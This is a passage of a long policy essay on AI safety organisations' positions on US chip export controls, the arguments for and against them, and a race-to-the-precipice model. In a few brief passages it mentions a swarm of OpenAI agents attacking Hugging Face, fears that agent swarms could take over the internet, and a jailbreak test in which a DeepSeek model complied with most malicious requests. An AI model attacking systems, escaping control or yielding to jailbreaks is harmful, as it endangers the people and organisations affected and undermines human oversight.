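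IAPS wrote its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* when the Trump administration was already planning to replace the framework. IAPS wanted the new rule to be strong but "streamlined", and warned that an overly broad or complex rule could hold back legitimate trade and strain relations with allies. This is the clearest concern any of the five expressed about the downsides of chip controls. IAPS still wanted importing countries, including allies, to uphold American controls or face strict limits on the chips they could buy.

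IAPS was more worried about enforcement than about the rule's scope. It noted that smugglers had moved large numbers of restricted chips into China. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had also reportedly produced enough parts for a million of Huawei's AI chips despite American sanctions. A stricter rule would not have stopped either, since both were already illegal or were meant to be.

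### The H20 and the GAIN AI Act

ARI was also the most active of the five on chip sales. On a Friday in April 2025, it asked BIS to restrict the H20 (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*). Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of the chip. The Commerce Department confirmed new licence requirements the following Tuesday, and ARI welcomed them (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*). The timing is poor evidence that ARI's letter caused the decision, because four days is very little time to change a federal policy and IAPS had asked for the same restriction a month earlier.

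In its April letter, ARI argued that restricting the H20 would also give the administration leverage in its trade dispute with China. The administration used the H20 this way three months later, when Lutnick described renewed sales as part of a deal for rare-earth magnets. ARI then objected to linking chip controls to trade. Its published letter to Lutnick of 28 July ended, "This is not a question of trade. It is a question of national security" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

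This was the letter from twenty security specialists and former officials that Matt Pottinger signed. Carson is listed first, followed by Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass. Most of the others had worked in national security or at think tanks known for tough views on China, including two people from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute. Few of them would count as AI safety advocates.

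The letter used China hawks' arguments and did not mention AI accidents or loss of control. The signatories expected the Chinese military to use the H20, because Beijing requires civilian technology to serve military purposes too. They also warned that every H20 uses memory and factory capacity that could be used to make chips for American buyers, and that reversing one restriction would encourage China to ask for more.

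In September Carson and Cass wrote to the Senate in support of the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Nvidia had said there was no real shortage of chips. They replied by quoting its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had told investors a few weeks before that "everything's sold out". They also argued that the act would not hurt Nvidia if its claim was true, since a company with enough chips for everyone could fill American orders and still sell to China.

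That is a good reply to the claim that the act addressed a problem that didn't exist, but it doesn't quite show that the act would have had no drawbacks. Nvidia would still have had to certify its American orders before each sale, and a Chinese customer might have preferred a supplier whose deliveries did not depend on American demand. Carson and Cass thought the act was worth these drawbacks for the sake of American companies and universities. They stressed that it would not restrict sales to allies, and called it "an America First pro-innovation, market-based approach". Their case, like the July letter, contained no argument about AI catastrophe.

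### The bills of 2026

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrated on smuggling. According to its own list of posts, it published a post on why America needed the Chip Security Act in September 2025, answered objections in another that December, and formally endorsed the bill on 2 March 2026. In the endorsement, the fund estimated that smugglers had diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. It said that such chips were used in missile simulations and in the surveillance of Uyghurs. It also praised the leaders of the House select committee on China by name.

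The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promised that the bill's location checks would work "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes", addressing a fear that both Nvidia and Chinese officials had raised. But *Action Fund Policy Priorities* includes a longer-term aim that is close to a kill switch, calling for hardware that would make chips unusable in unauthorised countries. The Action Fund appears to have sincerely supported the milder bill, although it wanted more than the bill offered.

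Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supported more of the chip bills than any of the other four organisations. In July 2026, when the Senate put the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts into its defence bill, Rocco reported that ARI had endorsed all three. Carson said the bills would help the government counter foreign actors trying "legally and illegally" to get American technology. ARI also welcomed a committee vote for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling. IAPS had proposed such rewards in its March 2025 submission.

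None of the documents counted here is specifically about Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales. The AI Overwatch Act was partly a response to that decision, so ARI's endorsement of the act suggests that it opposed the decision. The lack of a specific document from the other four organisations does not mean that they accepted the sales.

### The positions in one table

The table lists the eleven documents with a clear position on chip controls. "Catastrophe" includes accidents, loss of control and deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon.

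| Organisation | Date | Document | Measure | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Before 15 January 2025 | Statement reported by MacKenzie | AI Diffusion Rule | Asked for tighter controls | China |
| ARI | April 2025 | Letter to BIS reported by MacKenzie | H20 restriction | Asked for tighter controls | China |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 28 July 2025 | Letter to Lutnick | H20 sales | Asked for tighter controls | China |
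| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 9 September 2025 | Letter to the Senate | GAIN AI Act | Asked for tighter controls | China |
| ARI | July 2026 | Statement reported by Rocco | AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts | Asked for tighter controls | China |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18 March 2025 | Action Plan submission | Export controls, location checks | Asked for tighter controls | Both |
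| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2 March 2026 | Endorsement | Chip Security Act | Asked for tighter controls | China |
| Future of Life Institute | 14 March 2025 | Action Plan submission | Licences and location checks for chips | Asked for tighter controls | Both |
| IAPS | 14 March 2025 | Action Plan submission | H20 restriction, enforcement | Asked for tighter controls | China |
| IAPS | 2025 | Comment to BIS | AI Diffusion Rule and its successor | Supported with reservations | China |
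| MIRI | 14 May 2025 | Comment to BIS | AI Diffusion Rule | Supported with reservations | Both |

IAPS appears under both positions but is counted among the organisations that asked for tighter controls, because it wanted BIS to restrict a chip that was still legal to sell.

| Position | Organisations | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for tighter controls | 4 | 9 |
| Supported with reservations | 1 | 2 |
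| No position found | 0 | – |
| Criticised | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0 | 0 |
| Not classified | 6 | – |

Counting organisations is more informative than counting documents, because ARI produced five of the eleven documents. Including ARI is debatable, because it describes its purpose as public-interest advocacy on emerging technologies, which is broader than preventing an AI catastrophe. IAPS describes its aims as improving national competitiveness and reducing emerging risks. A strict definition of an AI safety organisation would exclude both. Of the remaining three, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FLI asked for tighter controls, and MIRI supported them with reservations.

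The record shows that not all AI safety organisations oppose chip controls, but more than half of the eleven are unclassified, so it can't establish that most support them.

### China, catastrophe or both

Eight of the eleven documents cite only China's military, its human rights abuses or competition with it as reasons for chip controls. None cites the risk of AI catastrophe as its only reason.

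The three organisations that give both reasons still differ a good deal. FLI worried that a powerful model in the wrong hands could help "terrorists to build a bioweapon", and the Action Fund wanted to keep chips from rogue actors. A China hawk can share these worries without believing that AI might escape human control. FLI believes it might, but proposed a moratorium and off-switches to address that risk. Of the three, only MIRI discussed chip controls together with a general pause in dangerous AI development, which most China hawks would not want unless China stopped too.

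It is hard to tell how far the organisations' stated reasons were their real ones, because they were writing to officials who cared a great deal about China. Trump had made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and IAPS quoted this in its submission and presented its advice as a way to achieve it. An organisation that most feared losing control of AI might well have led with China because that argument was more likely to persuade officials.

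But changing the wording for Trump can't explain everything. For ARI at least, the simplest explanation is that it meant what it wrote. ARI made its statement about playing hardball before Trump returned to office, when it was trying to persuade Biden's Commerce Department. Carson had been a senior Pentagon official, and there is no particular reason to doubt that he worries about the Chinese military.

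### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The eleven documents contain nothing from 2022 or 2023. ARI and IAPS did not yet exist when BIS issued its first AI chip rule in October 2022. The other organisations may have had opinions about the rule, but these documents are not evidence that any of them campaigned for it. The documents therefore do not support Jacobin's claim about who shaped the 2022 controls, although that claim was mainly about CSET.

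In 2024 several of the organisations worked on subjects close to chip controls. IAPS published research in April on location checks and in May on whether consumer graphics cards were a weak point in the controls. In June the Future of Life Institute (2024) responded to a Senate plan for AI policy and included a section on compute security and export controls. MIRI (2024) wrote to BIS in October about a proposed rule that would have required AI developers to report on their models and computing clusters. That rule concerned what companies did in America, so MIRI's letter is not a position on chip exports.

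By 2025 the requests were much more specific. IAPS and ARI both named the H20, and ARI raised it repeatedly as the government restricted the chip and then allowed it again. ARI began writing to Congress as well as the Commerce Department. This made sense once the administration had shown it would loosen its own rules, because a law would be harder to reverse. The two organisations that endorsed bills in 2026 wanted Congress to limit what the Commerce Department could allow or to improve its enforcement.

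In May 2025 MIRI supported a rule that aimed to stop China from obtaining American chips. By November it wanted China as a partner in controlling AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by MIRI researchers, proposed that the United States and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous AI development while preserving access to current AI applications that are safe.

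These aims are compatible, because a government can restrict chips while it negotiates, and an agreement to stop AI development would also need some way to control chips. MIRI had already raised a coordinated pause in its May comment. But the November proposal makes it seem less likely that MIRI supported the Diffusion Rule out of a wish for American dominance, because it would place limits on the United States that other supporters of the rule, such as Moolenaar and Sobolik, had not asked for.

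### Think tanks with mixed missions

CSET, RAND, CNAS and the Institute for Progress study AI risks but also work on defence, economic growth or competition with China. Counting them would make support for chip controls look stronger but would show little about the positions of AI safety advocates.

Several AI safety organisations replied to the White House in March 2025. CNAS (2025) called for better export controls, faster construction of data centres and a strategy to promote American AI abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) asked for better export control policy, more capacity to enforce it and government support for American open-source AI. FLI, by contrast, had asked that open-source models not be exempt from export controls.

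CSET wrote to BIS about the October 2023 chip rule, mainly to discuss how to judge whether a large AI model might have "capabilities of concern" and what should follow from that judgement. It warned of "numerous technical and policy challenges" at each step. This is technical advice on how to write a rule, and it would be a stretch to count it as support or opposition. This comparison does not cover RAND's position.

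The mixed think tanks and the safety organisations also rely on each other's work. ARI's July letter cited the Institute for Progress for the claim that the H20 was better than the more powerful H100 at running models. Tim Fist, one of the researchers behind that analysis, also signed the letter. He had earlier written a CNAS report on secure chips with Onni Aarne, whose work on location checks IAPS published. IAPS then cited both in its advice to the White House. This is not improper, but because the organisations draw on the same few researchers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached its view separately.

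### What AI safety researchers think, and what happens in private

There seems to be no published survey of AI safety researchers' views on chip controls. The organisations' positions are a poor substitute. Policy staff or a director usually write an organisation's letters to Congress, and researchers who disagree have no reason to sign them. Many safety researchers work at universities or AI companies and belong to none of these organisations. Hundreds of experts signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, but it doesn't mention chips or China.

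A useful survey would need questions about particular measures, because a researcher might support location checks to stop smuggling, oppose a ban on the H20 and have no opinion about chipmaking machines. It would also need questions about reasons, because a researcher who wants America to win and one who wants everyone to slow down could give the same answer.

These eleven documents also can't rule out that an organisation's private lobbying differed from its public position. Federal lobbying reports list the bills that an organisation discussed with officials, but they don't have to include its position on them. An organisation could endorse a bill in public and accept a much weaker version in a meeting, or quietly oppose a bill without signing a letter. It seems unlikely, though, that ARI secretly opposed the three bills it campaigned for in public.

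The organisations' agreement may also be less independent than it looks, because some of them share a funder. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, has also given money to the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. Now called Coefficient Giving, it supports the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, which looks for ways to close gaps in compliance and enforcement. This support is stronger evidence of the foundation's interest in chip controls than its 2019 grant to CSET, but it came much later, so it is weak evidence of what the foundation wanted in 2022.

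Elon Musk paid for FLI's first research grants and was still one of its external advisers in March 2025, when he was also running his own AI company. Controls that held back Chinese competitors would benefit his company, but the moratorium and closer antitrust scrutiny of AI companies that FLI also asked for could have hurt it.

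## Why do many people worried about AI catastrophe support chip controls?

AI safety organisations have mostly justified chip controls to officials by pointing to China. But people who fear a catastrophe from AI itself also have four arguments that do not depend on who governs the rival country:

- fewer developers could build dangerous models;
- a longer lead would give developers time for safety work;
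- officials can count chips, which would help them check an international agreement on AI;
- a country that holds the chips has something to offer in negotiations.

Many supporters add that authoritarian governments should not have the most powerful AI. This is closer to what China hawks think.

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have relied heavily on the argument about time. That argument holds only if developers use their lead to work on safety, and there is little evidence so far that they do.

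### Fewer developers

If every company that builds very powerful AI has some chance of losing control of it or letting terrorists misuse it, each extra company adds to the total risk. Training such a model takes thousands of advanced chips, so a government that restricts chips also limits how many companies can try.

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, that could build models at or near the frontier. He thought that DeepSeek's place among them depended on how many chips it could get. Take an invented 2% chance per year of a disaster at each company, independent of the others. With six companies, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

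1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

and without the Chinese company it is 9.6%. On these assumptions, controls aimed at China leave most of the danger in place, because most of the developers are American.

The controls would matter more if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives some evidence that they are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. These findings are reasonable evidence about misuse, but they don't show which companies are more likely to lose control of a model.

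It is also unclear whether having fewer developers always reduces the danger. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites a mathematical model of teams racing to build AI. In this model, when each team knows its own ability but not its rivals', adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability, but at higher levels "the effect is reversed".

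Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a newsletter essay by a supporter of the controls, accepts the basic reasoning but criticises American researchers for skipping a step, since people everywhere might agree that fewer hands should hold powerful AI but won't agree on whose. It also sees no clear safety need to hold back the Chinese frontier models of the time, and suggests renting China computing power under supervision but not selling it chips. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 instead restricted renting too.

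### Time for safety work

Testing a powerful model and fixing the problems found takes time. A developer with a rival close behind may skip some of this work for fear of losing its lead, while one further ahead could finish it and stay in front. Chip controls are supposed to lengthen US developers' lead over China. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official now at Anthropic, testified for the company in December 2025, telling senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra 2025).

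Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that a lead of two years instead of two months could decide whether developers made superintelligent AI safely, because the country in front could give up part of a long lead to do more safety work. He put at least as much weight on stopping Chinese spies from stealing American research as on chips. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could warn about races and also support export controls, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed", because he worried about a race between equally matched countries.

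A simple example shows why the length of the lead matters. Suppose a safety measure costs the leading country six months of progress. If it starts 12 months ahead, it can take the measure and still be six months ahead. If it starts four months ahead, it ends up two months behind. In general,

lead left = L − r × d

where L is the starting lead in months, d is the delay in months, and r is the rival's speed during the delay as a share of its normal speed.

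| Starting lead (L) | Delay (d) | Rival's speed (r) | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 | −2 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 1 month |

The first two rows assume that the rival keeps going at full speed, that the leading country knows how far ahead it is, that six months of work makes the model safer, and that all the leading country's companies take the measure together. If only one company stops for six months, its American competitors can overtake it, no matter how far behind China is.

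The assumption about the rival's speed may be wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy and slow down too, as in the last row of the table.

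The effect on the American lead depends on what the Americans delay. If they keep building but delay each public release by another six months, the article predicts that the gap will stay about the same or even widen. If they limit the computing power they use, or the use of AI to do AI research, it predicts that they will lose part of the lead but probably not all of it. Safety measures would then use up less of the lead than in the simple example, so a shorter lead might be enough. But the article's optimistic forecast depends partly on China being short of chips.

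*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) measures the American advantage in chips instead of months. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI systems take over more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces human researchers, so a country with many more chips could slow down now and speed up again if it had to. This plan would be at risk if export controls failed while the United States was going slowly, a possibility Parrack also considers.

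### Counting chips

Governments that agree to limit AI will want to know whether others are cheating. Nobody can see from outside what software a company is writing, but the chips it needs to train a large model are easier to detect because they fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the maximum amount of training it could do.

For example, if a site has 10,000 H200s and achieves 40% of their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, then in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it can perform

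10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

A training run that takes 100 days would take 1,000 days with a tenth of the chips. An agreement could limit training by limiting how many chips a site may have, as long as no one hides large numbers of chips elsewhere. Export controls help check for hidden chips because licences and sales records show where chips went, and location checks could show whether they stayed there.

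In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he thought smugglers could conceal $1 billion of trade but would struggle to conceal $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move in secret. He also put the cost of 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation at about $1 billion, so smugglers might be able to hide that many. If all 50,000 were H200s, they could perform five times as many operations as the site in the example. Counting chips could therefore expose a huge secret project, but it would be less reliable for enforcing a low limit.

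In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared advanced chips to the materials for nuclear weapons and proposed that governments track where each chip is, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. They did not want the United States to use its chips to seek a monopoly on superintelligence. They expected rivals to sabotage any country that tried, and thought this threat could deter every country from trying. Their case for chip controls therefore depends much less on a long American lead than Aschenbrenner's does.

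The need to count chips is a better argument for tracking them than for refusing to sell them. Inspectors could use location checks to count Nvidia chips more easily than they could count Huawei chips that China made for itself. An advocate who cared only about verification could support the Chip Security Act and still allow some tracked chips to go to China. That advocate would also have a strong reason to support controls on chipmaking machines, because chips are easier to count when only a few factories can make them.

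### Something to offer in negotiations

Some people worried about AI catastrophe think the United States should keep its advantage in chips until it can trade that advantage for an agreement with China on dangerous AI. They argue that a country has more reason to accept limits on a race when it is losing than when it expects to win. It may also want chips that the leading country can supply, so China would have less reason to negotiate if it already had them.

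Amodei proposed a version of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about AI's benefits, such as curing diseases. In a section on peace and governance, he suggested that democracies should block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then offer AI's benefits to any country that supported them, until their remaining opponents were better off accepting the offer too. Aschenbrenner also wanted to offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

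Neither plan would require the United States to sell China chips. China's incentives would be a share of the benefits of AI and the threat of falling further behind. Anthropic likewise wrote in *2028* that talks with China on safety had the best prospects while the United States had "a large capabilities advantage".

It isn't clear what China would accept. According to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. Safety advocates who oppose the controls emphasize this objection more.

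The argument about negotiation can also conflict with the argument about time. If the United States traded away its advantage in chips for an agreement and the agreement failed, it could no longer use that advantage to protect its lead. People who accept both arguments would need the agreement itself to provide enough time for safety work.

### Keeping AI from authoritarian governments

Anthropic argues in *2028* that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could do this work instead. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He also listed AI companies as a danger, though chip controls on China would not reduce the danger from American ones.

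Amodei's essay on DeepSeek rests mainly on this worry about power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he expected a "bipolar" world in which both the United States and China had such AI, and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies having such AI, at least for a time. He added in a footnote that the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", and that everyone should share in AI's medical and scientific benefits.

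Fear of Chinese power is a different kind of reason because it is about what a government would do with AI that works as intended. Better safety research does not weaken this reason and could strengthen it, because a dictator can do more harm with AI that reliably obeys. Someone who only feared losing control of AI could accept a deal in which both countries stopped at the same level, but someone who feared Chinese power would want the United States to stay ahead even then.

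Some safety advocates support the controls but dislike arguing for them this way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought treating China so openly as an adversary was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

### Anthropic's two scenarios and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Anthropic combined most of these arguments in *2028*. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic published it on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States blocks chip smuggling, restricts rented computing power abroad and prevents Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does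 none of this and Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

Anthropic uses the argument about time as its safety reason for preferring the longer lead. It adds that in a close race governments, too, would hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. But its paper gives more space to military power, cyberattacks and repression.

Ding replied about two weeks later with seven criticisms, beginning with the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now Anthropic was planning for 2028. Ding had been hearing since 2017 that such AI was two years away. If transformative AI takes ten years to affect national power, he argued, China has time to respond to the controls by building its own chip industry, which makes them look much less worthwhile.

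He also rejected Anthropic's claim that governments could put new AI abilities to military use within weeks. He had studied more than ten earlier technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, and found that adoption took decades. He doubted that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He thought Anthropic was wrong to describe only two possible futures. The internet had not brought democracy to China or Russia, so he saw little reason to expect that Chinese AI would spread dictatorship.

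Anthropic had warned that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws, the Chinese government would have had it first. Ding saw "some validity" in this but found the Chinese disclosure rules ambiguous. He questioned whether Anthropic should complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. He was "not convinced" that a large American lead would make AI safer, and warned that tighter controls would make cooperation with China harder.

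Ding's evidence about slow adoption is strongest against Anthropic's military claims, because an army has to reorganise and retrain before it can use a new technology well. It is weaker against the fear of losing control, since a dangerous AI system could cause harm before most businesses had adopted it. His account of past failed predictions is a good reason to distrust precise dates. But Amodei has since written that AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If he is right, earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI.

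### Do developers spend a lead on safety?

Supporters of the time argument do not always plan to use the lead for safety. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei suggested that the United States could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A growing lead may reduce the pressure to cut corners, but the country that holds it is not using much of it to slow down.

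Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the time argument, because a company with no lead can't pause without falling behind. But it also means that chip controls alone would not make Anthropic pause. Its main competitors include OpenAI and Google, and keeping chips from China does not put it further ahead of either.

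Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down, though not stop training models. His main reasons were the faster progress of that summer and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek coordination with China.

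Amodei held to his position on chips when he proposed an AI slowdown. He urged the US government to refuse China both powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*), which is almost the wording Jake Sullivan used in 2022.

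Amodei thought American companies could slow down without China's agreement only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises his reasoning that if they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them and endanger national security. He thought chip controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years, but he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Most of the extra lead would come too late for the danger he thought most urgent, so any slowdown in the next year would have to rely mainly on the existing US lead or on an agreement with China.

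He was cautious about such an agreement. Kumari reports that he wanted either strong verification or terms narrow enough that no country could gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. Banning certain dangerous uses of AI would be easier than limiting the overall speed of AI development, because each side would be strongly tempted to break a speed limit.

Trump wanted to keep the American lead over China but not use it to slow AI development. He called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, KNBA reports. Without the government's help, even willing companies may find it hard to slow down together. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult.

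Anthropic has shown some signs of making sacrifices for safety. By November it had started working with outside evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claimed that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, but maintains that at other times it doesn't. Even if Amodei is right, a commercial lead over other American companies is different from the national lead over China that chip controls are meant to protect. To support the time argument, Anthropic would need to show that it had delayed a model for safety because China was far enough behind.

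## Why do other AI safety advocates oppose or doubt chip controls?

Amodei wants companies to slow AI development and the United States to keep chips from China. Other people who fear an AI catastrophe think withholding chips makes an agreed slowdown less likely. In their view, chip controls destroy trust, make safety work look like American strategy to people in China, and encourage both countries to race. Some also doubt that superintelligent AI would be any safer under American control.

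Only some of these critics want to end the controls. The best-known critics object mainly to talk of a race with China, or to calling the controls "AI safety".

### Opposing the controls or opposing the race language

Safety advocates began to question the controls about a week after BIS issued the October 2022 rule. Stephen Clare posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on the Effective Altruism Forum, with questions about how the rule would affect global catastrophic risks. Some effective altruists liked the idea of delaying Chinese AI but worried that the United States would lose influence over China and that war would become more likely. They gave more weight to the delay if they thought dangerous AI was a few years away, and more to influence if they thought it was decades away. When Jacobin accused longtermists in 2023 of pushing a new cold war, a forum post about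 the article described a "conundrum" for a movement that wants both to make AI safe and to prevent a war between great powers.

A few effective altruists oppose the controls outright and welcomed Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. They want an immediate international pause if superintelligent AI is close, and they think the controls make it harder for countries to agree to one.

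Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has made the best-known case against describing AI development as a race. He calls the story of a race to a "decisive strategic advantage" a "dangerous fiction", according to a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. A country with such an advantage could dominate all others militarily and economically. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story misrepresents what China is doing and could become self-fulfilling.

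His paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is more cautious than its title. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he accepts that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. The "fiction" is therefore mostly about the present race. In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke mention that some US experts blame export controls for making it harder to work with China on AI governance. But their own criticism is of the race narrative, and they do not ask Washington to lift the controls.

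Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint about Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the controls. Mowshowitz had written in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) that if the government was going to prioritise winning the AI race, it should at least try to win. Ngo called this "bizarre" and an example of a common mistake among safety advocates. Someone can support keeping chips from China without accepting that the United States should be racing.

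### Is China racing?

The warning that controls could provoke a race holds only if China is not already racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI and that Beijing has not tried to centralise the country's computing power. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Funding levels also suggest that China is not racing. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

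This is fairly good evidence about the government's priorities, although the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. It is weaker evidence against chip controls, because the controls may be one reason China is not racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, selling those developers many more chips could make a race more attractive.

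Critics can reply that fear could change Beijing's priorities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers: a rival might win the race, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Governments cannot measure a rival's AI capabilities as easily as they can count its missiles, so each may misjudge the balance of power. A government that fears, even mistakenly, that the other side is about to gain the ability to strike first could be quicker to attack in a crisis.

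Chip controls could add to this fear because they are meant to shift the balance. Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States wanted the largest lead possible, which gave any Chinese official who believed him reason to worry. But Beijing would also be frightened if American companies pulled ahead simply by working faster. Controls at least slow China down without speeding the United States up, which might leave American companies under less pressure to hurry.

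### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how a lead and hostility between rivals affect safety. Jeffrey Ding cited this model in his reply to Anthropic. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions:

- Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI.
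- It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Enmity measures what a team expects to lose if its rival succeeds, so it can be high even between people who don't hate each other.

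Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. The team that is behind can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It has two options:

- If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level.
- If it cuts its own safety just enough to win, it can expect almost s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to cut its safety as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ. Rearranged, this means that s can be at most Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses

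s = Δ ÷ e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. It has no reason to choose less, because that would add risk when it is already going to win.

Suppose the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. The follower can expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win, and no more than 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.7, the follower could expect 0.14 by letting it win but almost 0.3 by overtaking it. The follower would then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 70%.

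Chip controls could change both numbers in the formula:

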